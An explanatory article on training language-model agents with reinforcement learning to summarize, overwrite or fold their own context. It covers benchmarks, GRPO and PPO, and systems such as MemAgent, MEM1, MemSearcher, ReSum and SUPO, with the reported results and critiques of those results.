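# Reinforcement learning that trains language models to summarize or fold their own context

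## Why would a language model need to summarize its own context?

Context compaction is the practice of replacing the history of a language model's work with a shorter text, usually a summary, so that the work can continue. It is needed because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task produces more than that. For example, fixing a bug in a large codebase can mean opening dozens of files and running the tests many times. Developers can simply ask the model for a summary. Since 2025, research groups and companies have also used reinforcement learning to train models to write better ones. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the choices from its successful attempts more likely. Writing the summary is one of those choices, so training rewards it when the task succeeds.

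### How an agent fills its window

Language models read and write text as tokens, chunks of roughly four characters each in English, though text full of numbers and symbols needs more tokens. A model's *context window* is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can read at once. Its *working context* is the text it is given at one moment of a task, which may be much shorter than the full record of the task so far. Context windows have grown large, and OpenAI's developer page for GPT-6 Astra lists one of 1,050,000 tokens, enough for several long novels.

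An agent is a language model together with a *harness*, the software that runs the model's tools and assembles its context. The model keeps nothing in mind between one call and the next, so the harness has to supply the history each time:

1. The harness gives the model the task and the full history so far.
2. The model writes its next action, which is some reasoning and usually a tool call, such as opening a file or running a search.
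3. The harness runs the tool and appends both the action and the result to the history.
4. The loop starts again, until the model gives a final answer.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, write the loop as a product of probabilities. If $q$ is the task, $a_i$ the model's action at step $i$ and $o_i$ the tool result that follows, then the probability of a whole interaction $\tau$ with $T$ steps is

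$$p(\tau \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} \pi(a_i \mid q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, o_{i-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the model. Everything to the right of the bar is what the model has to read before it acts, and that part gets longer at every step. Compaction swaps it for something shorter.

Tool results take up most of the context. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes a run in which a research agent had to compare eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. The context grew from 1,058 tokens at the start to 166,043 after the agent had read four documents, and to 335,279 when it gave its final answer on the fifth turn. File contents made up 96.3 per cent of the final context, and the agent's own reasoning 1.7 per cent. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the run would have stopped after three turns, with half of the documents unread.

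The model processes the history again at every call, so the total cost is higher than the final length suggests. Over those five turns, the inputs add up to about a million tokens. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the general rule that total token use grows quadratically with the number of calls. Providers charge less for text that the model has processed before (a tenth of the normal input price, for GPT-6 Astra), but processing it again still adds to the bill.

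### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on compaction comes from three sets of test tasks.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests search with 830 hard questions, each with a short answer that is easy to check. The benchmark it grew out of, BrowseComp, sends agents onto the live web, where search results keep changing. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, which includes about six documents of real evidence per question and many near misses. A grader model compares the agent's answer with the known one. GPT-5 scored 55.9 per cent with a classic keyword-matching search engine and 70.1 per cent with a modern one, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same engine.

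SWE-bench Verified tests bug fixing with 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each problem gives the agent a real issue report and the code from before the fix. The agent never sees the tests. It passes if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that already passed still do. OpenAI created this set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Reviewers looked at 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. These faults don't invalidate a comparison between two ways of managing context with the same model, though a model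 that partly remembers the fix presumably has less need of good notes.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a computer's command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists scientific computing, machine learning, security and system administration among the subjects. Each task consists of a written instruction, an isolated software environment, a script that checks the result and a reference solution. Each task counts for 1.1 points, so small differences in score mean little. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench (2026) team released version 2.1, which repairs 28 tasks, and most of the agents it retested scored higher on the new version. The harness can also affect the score, so Epoch AI lists results for pairs of model and harness.

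Most published experiments on compaction use small or mid-sized open models that score far below the frontier. The models below solve roughly 45 to 55 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0 per cent in June 2026, and 88.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to DataNorth AI's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The experiments are useful for showing how much a method changes a particular model's score.

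### What an agent can do when the window is full

Sun and colleagues compared several options using Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, with no further training. They tested it on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions and all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. The numbers are percentages solved.

| When the window fills | Largest working context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
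| Stop | 32,768 tokens | 28.6 | 43.6 |
| Summarize on instruction and carry on | 32,768 tokens | 38.6 | 48.8 |
| Use a window ten times as long | 327,680 tokens | 47.8 | 55.2 |

Stopping when the context window is full is simple, but the model then fails every task that does not fit. On both benchmarks, summarizing gave about half the improvement that a longer window did. The summarizing agent also needed 17.4 tool calls per search question, compared with 10.8 for the agent with the long window. Some of the extra calls may have repeated searches whose results were missing from the summary.

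A longer context window can hold more of a task, but filling it can be expensive. Once a prompt to GPT-6 Astra passes 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges double for the input and 50% more for the output. Longer contexts also lead to what developers call *context rot*, which Isabella He describes as a model recalling any given detail less accurately as the number of tokens in its window grows. In her run, the first document was still in the window at the end, but nearly 300,000 tokens came after it. A long enough task will also fill even a million-token window.

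Another option is to throw old text away. The simplest way is a sliding window, where the harness drops the oldest text. A more careful method removes only old tool results and keeps a record of the calls, so the agent can reopen a file if needed. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared this second method with prompted summaries on SWE-bench Verified, using five model configurations. Removing old tool results halved the cost compared with keeping everything, and solved as many problems as summarizing did, sometimes slightly more. Combining the two methods was a little cheaper still.

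That result casts doubt on whether summaries are worth the trouble, but it probably depends on the task. An agent that fixes bugs can quickly reread a file, while the output of a three-hour computation takes much longer to recover. Hiding tool results also leaves the agent's own reasoning in place, so the history keeps growing, only more slowly.

Summarizing can shorten every part of the context, but it loses information. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session with the company's coding agent, assumes a summary 12 per cent as long as the conversation it replaces. The summary keeps the user's requests, important code snippets, errors and their fixes, and the remaining work. It drops the full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning, so the agent no longer has the exact code it read. Writing such a summary requires guessing what will matter later. Cassano and Rush write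 in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, a research post from the coding-tool company Cursor, that both summaries and sliding windows can make the model forget critical information.

### Learning from the final result

A model might learn to guess better what will matter, if training can distinguish good guesses from bad ones. Reinforcement learning does this with a score. The simplest kind is an *outcome reward*, given once at the end of an attempt, which is 1 if the tests pass or the answer is right and 0 otherwise. A complete attempt, from the first token to the final result, is called a *rollout*. The reward does not indicate which steps in a rollout helped.

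GRPO (group relative policy optimization) turns such scores into a training signal with very little machinery. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each rollout with the group's average. Suppose four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the two successes did better than expected by 0.5 and the two failures worse by 0.5. These differences, +0.5 and −0.5, are the *advantages*. The usual version of GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group:

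$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts. In the example, the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the scaled advantages are +1 and −1.

A success gets a larger advantage when it is rare. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so the unscaled advantage is +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. If all four rollouts succeed, or all four fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. The choice of training tasks therefore matters. Sun and colleagues, for instance, ran their baseline agent eight times on each candidate coding task and discarded the tasks it solved every time.

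Training then goes through the tokens that the model wrote and makes each one more likely if its advantage is positive, less likely if it is negative. It skips the tokens of tool results, since the model did not choose those. There is also a brake. Let $r$ be the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. The token contributes

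$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the quantity that training maximizes, where clip holds $r$ between the two limits and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Once a token's probability has moved by that fraction in the direction that the advantage calls for, moving it further gains nothing. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the model too much.

In this basic form, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the search that found the answer and the three pointless searches before it are reinforced equally. This partly evens out over many rollouts, because pointless steps turn up in failures as often as in successes, but learning about any single step is slow and noisy. PPO (proximal policy optimization), in the form relevant here, adds a second network, the *critic*, which reads the context at each token and predicts the reward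 from that point on. A token gets a higher advantage if the prediction rises after it than if it falls, so credit can differ within one rollout, and training no longer needs a group of attempts at the same task.

### Prompted and trained compaction

In *prompted compaction*, the model writes its summary from an instruction alone. The instruction in *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), for example, has nine headings, from the user's original request through files, errors and decisions to an optional next step, and asks for exact commands and error messages where they matter. The model follows the instruction as well as its general training allows. If the summary omits a file path and the agent then fails, the model isn't updated, so it may well omit the path again next time.

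*Trained compaction* closes that gap. The harness compacts the history during training too, so each rollout contains the summary and the work before and after it. Training then rewards or penalizes the summary's tokens based on the final result, as it does everything else the model wrote, so no one has to specify what a good summary contains. CompactionRL does this using PPO, with some corrections for the distance between a summary and the end of the task.

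Researchers were training models to summarize before these agents existed. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to choose between pairs of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and used reinforcement learning to train a model to write the kind people preferred. In compaction, though, the model writes the summary for itself, and the summary is judged by whether the model finishes the task.

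Training a model to summarize its context is worth the effort only if summaries differ enough to change results. Li and colleagues tested this by keeping one coding agent fixed and changing the model that wrote its summaries. The agent was GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model with 30 billion parameters, working on 200 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 49.0 per cent of them with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5 per cent with its own summaries, and 55.5 per cent with summaries by the newer Qwen3.5-27B. The agent compacted its history only about once per problem on average, so these differences came from roughly one summary per problem.

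The gap between 49.0 and 50.5 is three problems, which could easily be chance, because the agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across three runs with its own summaries. The gain from Qwen3.5-27B is ten problems and harder to attribute to chance, although Li and colleagues report no spread for that figure. The same agent solved 47.3 per cent when it had no compaction and stopped at 64,000 tokens. Compaction barely improved on that with the weakest summarizer and added about eight points with the strongest.

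It is less clear that the extra points come from better record-keeping. Qwen3.5-27B may just be better at programming. The instruction covers decisions and next steps, so its summaries could have included a diagnosis that GLM-4.7-Flash would not have reached by itself. An outcome reward reinforces both useful diagnoses and faithful records, but GLM-4.7-Flash might not reach 55.5 per cent just by learning to record its own history more accurately.

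## How does a model learn to keep a fixed-size memory and overwrite it?

The simplest form of trained compaction is *memory overwriting*. The model keeps one short memory text, reads some new input, and writes a new memory that replaces the old one. The memory has a maximum size, so the working context stays short however much the model has read. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to read very long documents this way. MEM1 and MemSearcher, also from 2025, applied the idea to agents that search for information.

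### Reading a document in chunks

MemAgent answers a question about a document that is far too long for the model to read at once. Yu and colleagues deliberately restricted the model to a window of 8,192 tokens. They set aside 1,024 tokens for the question, 5,000 for a chunk of the document, 1,024 for the memory and 1,024 for the model's output, which leaves about 120 for the prompt template. The procedure is a loop:

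1. The harness gives the model the question, the first chunk and an empty memory.
2. The model writes a new memory, keeping whatever may help to answer the question.
3. The harness discards the chunk and the old memory, then supplies the question, the next chunk and the new memory.
4. After the last chunk, the model receives only the question and the final memory, and answers.

If $q$ is the question, $c_k$ the $k$-th of $K$ chunks, $m_k$ the memory after that chunk and $y$ the answer, then

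$$m_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, c_k, m_{k-1}), \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, m_K)$$

where $\pi$ is the model. Anything missing from $m_K$ cannot affect the answer, unless the model happens to know it already.

The memory is ordinary text, so a person can read how it changes. In one example, the question is where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first chunk does not mention the film, but the model records a Swedish production team based in New York City as possibly relevant. The second chunk contains nothing useful, and the note stays the same. In the third chunk, one article names Adriana Trigiani as the director and another places her in Greenwich Village. The model adds both facts to the memory and keeps them there until it answers.

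Each chunk takes about the same amount of computation, so the total grows in proportion to the document's length. However, the model has to process the chunks in order because each update needs the previous memory. Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, measured an average of 225 seconds for a document of 896,000 tokens on an A100 graphics processor.

### Training on many conversations with one reward

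A rollout on a 60,000-token document consists of 13 separate conversations with the model: 12 memory updates and one answer. Basic GRPO expects a rollout to be a single sequence of text. Yu and colleagues instead treat each conversation as a training example of its own, and give all of them the advantage earned by the final answer, since that answer depends on the whole chain of memories. Their algorithm extends DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. For conversation $j$ of rollout $i$, the advantage is

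$$A_{i,j} = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. There is no $j$ on the right-hand side, so good and bad memory updates in the same rollout get the same advantage, as steps do in basic GRPO. Unlike the usual GRPO, this version leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

The group size $G$ was 16, so training on the 60,000-token document uses 16 rewards for 208 conversations. Clipping works as in GRPO. A small penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the model close to its starting version.

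Yu and colleagues trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in two stages. The first stage used 32,768 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. For each question, they hid the relevant articles among unrelated ones, making a set of 200 articles with roughly 30,000 tokens in total. They also removed the questions that a 7B model could answer without any documents, about half of them, because the model could have earned the reward on those whatever its memory contained. After about 400 training steps, the second stage added harder questions on long documents, with 2,560 examples of up to 60,000 tokens. The model therefore never practised more than about 12 overwrites in a row.

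### Results up to 3.5 million tokens

The main test uses 128 held-out HotpotQA questions and documents of 50 to 6,400 articles, built the same way as in the first training stage. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | 7K tokens | 112K | 896K | 3.5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 7B | 81.25 | 79.69 | 74.22 | 71.88 |
| MemAgent, 14B | 80.47 | 81.25 | 75.78 | 71.09 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with eight retrieved articles | 78.12 | 76.56 | 74.22 | 64.84 |
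| Qwen2.5-14B-1M, reading everything at once | 60.16 | 50.00 | 0.00 | not tested |

At 3.5 million tokens, the 7B model's score falls by 9.4 percentage points, or 12 questions out of 128. Yu and colleagues describe the loss as "less than 10%", which is true in percentage points, but the model loses 11.5 per cent of its original score. The documents in this test are almost 60 times as long as any it saw in training.

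The comparison with models that read everything at once is less informative than it looks. Most of those models could take only 120,000 tokens of input, so they were bound to miss much of the evidence in longer documents. The Qwen2.5-14B-1M model in the table could take 990,000 tokens and still scored zero at 896,000, but it is an older open model, so its score is weak evidence about current long-context systems.

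Most of MemAgent's improvement over plain models came from reinforcement learning. Without it, the procedure still beat the plain models on long inputs, but its accuracy fell steeply as the documents grew. Li, Yeh and Li tested the untrained procedure on Qwen2.5-14B, and its accuracy fell from 62.2 per cent at 7,000 tokens to 21.6 per cent at 896,000, even with a memory four times as large. The trained 14B model fell only from 80.5 to 75.8 per cent over the same range. On ordinary long-document questions, Yu and colleagues found that the untrained procedure helped only marginally and sometimes hurt performance.

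Yu and colleagues also tested whether the position of a fact matters. If overwriting gradually erases facts, the model should lose those at the start of the document most often. They split the key articles into two groups and placed them at chosen points, for example one group at the beginning and the other at the end, or both within the first fifth. For the 7B model, no placement changed accuracy by more than 5.5 points from its level with random order at any length, and every placement did slightly better on average. The longest documents in this test had 448,000 tokens, which required about 90 overwrites. The results rule out rapid forgetting over that distance, but not slow losses over several hundred more overwrites.

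### How reliable must each overwrite be?

At 5,000 tokens per chunk, a document of 3.5 million tokens takes about 700 overwrites. A fact from the first chunk has to survive nearly all of them. If each overwrite keeps the fact with probability $p$, and the overwrites are independent, then the fact reaches the end with probability of about $p^{700}$. For a 90 per cent chance of survival,

$$p = 0.9^{1/700} \approx 0.99985$$

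so each overwrite must keep the fact about 99.985 per cent of the time. That allows one loss in roughly 6,600 overwrites. At 99.9 per cent, the fact would survive only half the time, and at 99 per cent less than once in a thousand documents.

Forgetting across overwrites is hard to detect when training on short documents. A model that keeps a fact 99.9 per cent of the time at each overwrite still has it after 12 overwrites 98.8 per cent of the time. It would look almost perfect in training but lose half of its earliest facts at 3.5 million tokens.

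MemAgent's results suggest that it came close to the required reliability. If each question needs two facts from random places in the document, and forgetting caused the whole fall from 81.25 to 71.88 per cent, then each overwrite kept a fact roughly 99.98 per cent of the time. The untrained procedure is far worse. Li, Yeh and Li checked whether the right answer ever appeared in the memory and, if so, whether it was still there at the end. The share of answers that appeared stayed stable as documents got longer, but the share of those that survived to the end fell below 30 per cent at 896,000 tokens, or about 98 per cent retention per overwrite. Retention also depends on the model, since an untrained Qwen2.5-32B still had 78 per cent of the answers it had found.

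Real losses are not independent, however. The model can easily copy its memory forward when a new chunk adds nothing, but it risks losing facts when the memory is full. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the model had to find where a singer's former employer has its headquarters. By the 60th chunk, it had begun to fill its memory with the headquarters of unrelated companies. In chunk 289 it found the right one, Tata Consultancy Services in Mumbai, and added it to the end of the list, but the list was already so long that the size limit cut the new entry off. When the singer's connection to Tata turned up in chunk 433, the model linked the company to Faridabad, a city from another entry.

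Li, Yeh and Li reduce this risk without training by dividing the memory into four blocks and letting the model rewrite only the least recently rewritten block. With the same total memory, the untrained 14B model's accuracy at 896,000 tokens rose from 21.6 to 49.7 per cent, closing about half of the gap to the trained MemAgent. *When to Memorize and When to Stop* (2026) adds one gate that controls whether the model updates its memory and another that controls when it stops reading. It generally beats plain MemAgent and runs up to four times as fast.

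### What if the question comes later?

MemAgent is given the question before it starts to read, which makes the task much easier because it can discard almost all of the text. In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026) reimplemented MemAgent with its official prompts and tested it on seven tasks that involve finding facts in documents or conversations. Its average score fell from 59.9 to 17.7 when it got the question only after writing its memory. On HotpotQA, the source of MemAgent's training questions, the score fell from 51.6 to 11.7.

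In the same comparison, however, hiding the question raised the average on six classification tasks from 34.7 to 43.4. In these tasks, the model reads labelled examples and then labels a new one. A general record of the examples may be more useful for this than notes written with one case in mind.

The small memory is also part of the problem. *Fine-Mem* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also revealed the questions only after the memory was built. On a scale from 0 to 1, MemAgent averaged 0.226 and 0.198 on the paper's two collections of tasks, while a model that read the original text averaged 0.588 and 0.480. In the first collection, MemAgent's memory was about 840 tokens long and the original text about 10,800, so no amount of training would let the memory hold every detail that somebody might ask about.

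This limit is less severe for an agent, because the agent normally has its task from the start. But the agent often cannot tell which details the task will require. Yu and colleagues report a case where the question was about the younger brother of a guest star in a television episode. The model read that Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of Bill Murray, but did not save it, because nothing had yet connected Doyle-Murray to the episode. That connection appeared 72 chunks later, and the model could not go back. *Realize What Matters* (2026) identifies reading in a single pass as a basic limitation of the method, and *MemReread* (2026) proposes letting the model read the document again.

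The length test is also synthetic, and it is easy for any method that can spot a relevant article, because its documents consist of short, self-contained articles that are mostly unrelated to the question. Ordinary retrieval, which picks the eight articles most similar to the question and gives them to an untrained model, came within two questions of the 14B MemAgent's score at 896,000 tokens. At 3.5 million tokens, it was eight questions behind.

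LongBench-QA is more natural, with novels and research papers among its sources, but its documents are much shorter. The 14B MemAgent averaged 51.0 on it, compared with 42.0 for the same base model reading the text directly and 47.3 for the best retrieval setup. The published table overstates MemAgent's lead over retrieval because it lists the retrieval average as 39.4, apparently because Yu and colleagues divided the sum of five scores by six.

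Tasks that change the memory with every chunk are harder. Zhang and colleagues built Ledger-QA, a test based on conversations that mention purchases, with questions such as how much the user spent in total. Even when given the question in advance, MemAgent scored only 11.5 per cent after 500 conversations. In HotpotQA, the model could mostly copy its memory forward unchanged, but a running total needs a correct calculation at every relevant update, and one mistake carries through to the end.

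### MEM1: one text for memory and reasoning

A search agent chooses what to look up next based on what it has worked out so far, rather than reading a fixed document from beginning to end. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu et al., 2025) therefore merges memory and reasoning into one text, called the internal state. On each turn, the model writes a state in which it summarizes the information gathered so far and reasons about what to do next, and then writes a search query or a final answer. When the search results arrive, the model combines the old state, the query and the results into a new state. The harness then deletes everything except the task and the latest turn. It also supplies the number of turns remaining, because the model can't count turns that have been deleted.

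In MEM1, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using PPO with a critic. MEM1 joins the turns of a rollout into one long sequence, whereas MemAgent splits them into separate conversations. A mask hides from each token any text that had already been deleted when the model wrote it. The position numbers of some tokens differ slightly from those in the original run. Zhou and colleagues accepted this mismatch to save training time, because correcting it would have meant duplicating every state.

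Most existing search questions take only about two steps, so an agent has little to forget. Zhou and colleagues therefore combined two questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, Natural Questions, in each training task and gave the model a point for each exactly correct answer. They then tested the model on tasks with up to 16 questions. The table shows the average number answered correctly per task.

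| Method | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1, 7B | 0.709 | 1.87 | 1.97 |
| Same format, trained to imitate GPT-4o | 0.433 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Same format, untrained 7B | 0.262 | 0.97 | 0.396 |
| Full history, untrained 14B | 0.732 | 1.55 | 0.567 |

In its headline result, MEM1 scored 3.5 times as high as the 14B model on tasks with 16 questions, with a peak context of about 1,040 tokens compared with 3,840. It got about two of the 16 questions right. The 14B model also did worse on 16 questions than on eight, which is odd because all of its notes were in view and its context window was far from full. The scoring may explain some of this, because a response with the wrong number of answers gets zero for the whole task.

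MEM1 also seems to have a limit. Going from eight questions to 16 added only 0.1 correct answers, and the average running time hardly changed, from 8.68 to 8.70 seconds. MEM1 apparently did about the same amount of work and left most of the extra questions unresolved. A cap of 20 turns would have made it hard to research 16 questions properly in any case.

The results show that training with a final reward works better here than copying a stronger model. The model trained to imitate GPT-4o did reasonably well with two questions but almost completely failed with eight. Adding a reward for correct formatting made training converge faster but lowered the final score with two questions from 0.709 to 0.466. Even without that reward, the model searched less for a while as its score rose, probably because fewer searches meant fewer chances to break the format. It later learned to search more again.

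Zhou and colleagues also trained a version for WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product that fits a description. It scored 70.9, about the same as AgentLM-13B, a model almost twice its size, and its largest context was 810 tokens, compared with 2,360 for AgentLM-13B. On single search questions, where there is less to remember, MEM1 got 40.5 per cent right, while Search-R1, an agent trained on single questions with its full history in context, got 44.5 per cent. The shorter context saved a good deal of computation on these questions but did not improve accuracy.

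### MemSearcher: a separate memory for search

*MemSearcher* (Yuan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the memory separate from the reasoning. At the start of each turn, the model receives only the question and a memory of at most 1,024 tokens. It reasons, searches, reads the results and rewrites the memory, and the harness then deletes the reasoning and the results. The context stays below 4,000 tokens. As in MemAgent, each turn becomes a separate training example and is assigned the advantage calculated from the final answer, here within groups of five rollouts. The reward is based on how many words the answer shares with the correct one. A well-formatted answer with no words in common gets 0.1, and a badly formatted answer gets zero.

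The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the tests covered those two datasets and five others. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 14.4 to 43.8 per cent for a 3B model, from 25.8 to 48.9 for a 7B model and from 27.7 to 51.7 for a 14B model.

Most of that improvement probably has little to do with memory, because the untrained models also had to learn to search well and use the required format. Search-R1 is a better comparison, since it used the same training data but kept its full history. Its best versions scored 43.1 per cent at 7B and 47.8 at 14B, which puts MemSearcher ahead by 5.8 and 3.9 points. The two projects used different rewards, so memory may not account for all of that difference either.

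Yuan and colleagues also trained the 3B model to imitate successful runs from a 72B model. This averaged 28.5 per cent, compared with 43.8 for reinforcement learning. The larger model had not been trained to keep such a memory, so its runs may not have been very good examples.

They also varied the size of the memory from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On Bamboogle, one of the simpler datasets, 256 tokens were enough. On MuSiQue, whose questions are more complex, accuracy kept improving up to 1,024 tokens. The full history of these searches would usually fit in the model's window, so any gain from the memory probably came from clearing away irrelevant search results. These experiments do not test whether a fact can survive hundreds of overwrites.

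## How does an agent learn to summarize its history and carry on?

MemAgent and MEM1 rewrite their memory after every new piece of input, even when the window has room left. An agent can instead keep its full history until the window is nearly full, then summarize it and carry on from the summary. Between summaries it works as it would without compaction, so the method suits existing agents. Cursor's coding agent uses a version of it. Two systems from 2025, ReSum and SUPO, train agents to work this way. ReSum trains only the agent's actions, while SUPO trains the actions and the summaries together.

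### The loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. After each tool call, the harness measures the length of the context.
2. When the length passes a threshold, the harness adds an instruction that asks for a summary.
3. The model writes the summary.
4. The harness discards the history and builds a new context from the original task and the summary. Some harnesses also keep the last few turns.
5. The agent carries on until it gives a final answer or the context fills up again.

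Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, the paper that introduced SUPO, write this as a rule for the next context. Let $s_t$ be the context at step $t$, $a_t$ what the model writes, $o_t$ the tool result, $L$ the threshold and $v$ the instruction to summarize. Then

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (s_t, a_t, o_t) & \text{if this is shorter than } L \\ (s_t, a_t, o_t, v) & \text{if it has reached } L \\ (s_1, a_t) & \text{if } s_t \text{ already contains } v \end{cases}$$

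In the last case, $a_t$ is the summary and $s_1$ is the original task. When the context fills a second time, the history includes the first summary, and the model has to carry over whatever still matters from it. Repeated rewriting can therefore lose a fact, as in MemAgent, but the agents below rewrite their context a few times per task rather than hundreds.

In this invented example, an agent with a 32,000-token window and a 30,000-token threshold has to find out where the designer of the Port Ellery lighthouse studied.

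| Content of the context | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 500 | 500 |
| Search for the lighthouse, with ten results | 7,000 | – |
| Local history page that names the designer, Ada Moss | 10,000 | – |
| Search for Ada Moss, with ten results | 6,000 | – |
| Biography of a painter also called Ada Moss | 7,000 | – |
| Summary | – | 300 |
| Total | 30,500 | 800 |

A good summary might read: "The local history page says Ada Moss designed the lighthouse. The painter Ada Moss is a different person. I still need to find where the engineer studied, so I will search for Ada Moss with 'engineer' and 'university' next." Without the sentence about the painter, the agent might well open the painter's biography again.

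A single long tool result can push the context far past the threshold and leave no room for a summary. SUPO therefore sets the threshold at 95 per cent of the window and, once the context passes it, drops the latest tool call and its result before asking for the summary. The agent may have to repeat that call, which is harmless for a search. But if the call changed a file, the change would remain and the agent would have no record of it.

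ReSum and SUPO keep only the task and the summary. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes a harness that also keeps a fixed number of recent tool calls and results word for word. *ECHO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the latest turns, along with short notes on selected earlier ones. Recent turns help the agent keep track of where it is in the task, but they take up room in the new context.

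### ReSum: training the agent to work from summaries

*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to agents that search the web. It was first released in September 2025, and the results here come from the March 2026 revision. The agents were three versions of WebSailor, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters and a context window of 32,000 tokens. A separate model writes the summary when the conversation approaches that limit.

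Wu and colleagues instruct this summarizer to include only information that is certain and explicitly present in the conversation, and not to guess. They chose not to ask for a list of gaps or a plan, because they were concerned that this could get the agent stuck repeatedly checking its own work. SUPO's instruction for search tasks, by contrast, has headings for unverified points, promising leads, dead ends and the exact next action.

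The loop helped even without training the agent, but the gain depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries. Wu and colleagues tested the three agents on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, on BrowseComp, and on its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh. Averaged over the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, summaries by the open model Qwen3-30B raised the score by only 0.6 percentage points, while summaries by the larger GPT-OSS-120B raised it by 7.2 points. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B to imitate more than 9,000 summaries by GPT-OSS-120B. Summaries by the resulting model, ReSumTool-30B, raised the score by 4.5 points.

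Reinforcement learning then trains only the agent and leaves ReSumTool-30B fixed. The agent goes through 1,000 questions four times, with eight rollouts per question each time. Summaries divide each rollout into segments, which all get the same advantage, as MemAgent's conversations do. A rollout can include any number of summaries but at most 60 tool calls. It counts as a failure if it runs out of calls or breaks the required format.

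The baseline is ordinary GRPO, in which the agent trains with its full history and the rollout ends when the context window is full. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three agents. ReSumTool-30B generated all the summaries.

| Training of the agent | Summaries in the test | GAIA | BrowseComp-zh | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 34.1 | 15.1 | 7.3 |
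| None | yes | 41.0 | 18.3 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary GRPO | no | 36.9 | 17.9 | 8.1 |
| Ordinary GRPO | yes | 41.4 | 24.0 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with summaries | yes | 42.9 | 27.0 | 13.3 |

Training with summaries raised the summarizing agents' average score by 4.4 points. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 8.2 per cent, which does not match the paper's table of scores.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that the benefits of ordinary GRPO do not transfer to working from summaries. This is roughly true on GAIA and BrowseComp, where ordinary GRPO improved the summarizing agents by less than half a point. But on BrowseComp-zh it improved them by 5.7 points, twice as much as it improved the same agents without summaries, so some of what an agent learns from ordinary training does carry over, at least on that benchmark.

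Training with summaries still did better than ordinary GRPO on all three benchmarks, by 1.5 to 3.0 points. Some of this lead may come from training on longer rollouts, because the ordinary GRPO rollouts stopped at 40 tool calls or when the context window was full. The longer rollouts also made each training step take 33 to 69 per cent more time.

Wu and colleagues also trained the largest agent on the same questions with MEM1's method, which overwrites the agent's memory. It scored 19.5 per cent on BrowseComp, slightly above ReSum's 18.3, but did worse on the other two benchmarks, with 35.7 against 48.5 per cent on GAIA. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which they attribute to the constant rewriting. The two smaller agents could not follow MEM1's format well enough to be trained with it.

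ReSum helps less when the context window is larger. Wu and colleagues tested it on Tongyi DeepResearch, a stronger search agent that they did not train further. Summaries raised its BrowseComp score by 6.8 points with a 32,000-token limit, but by 2.3 points with a 128,000-token limit.

### SUPO: training the summaries as well

In ReSum, when a bad summary makes a rollout fail, training updates the agent but not the summarizer. SUPO (summarization augmented policy optimization) trains one model to do both jobs, so the summary's tokens get the same advantage as the rest of the rollout. Lu and colleagues show that each segment can be processed like an ordinary conversation, so existing training software needs few changes. They published the work at a conference in July 2026 under a new title, *Beyond the Context Window*.

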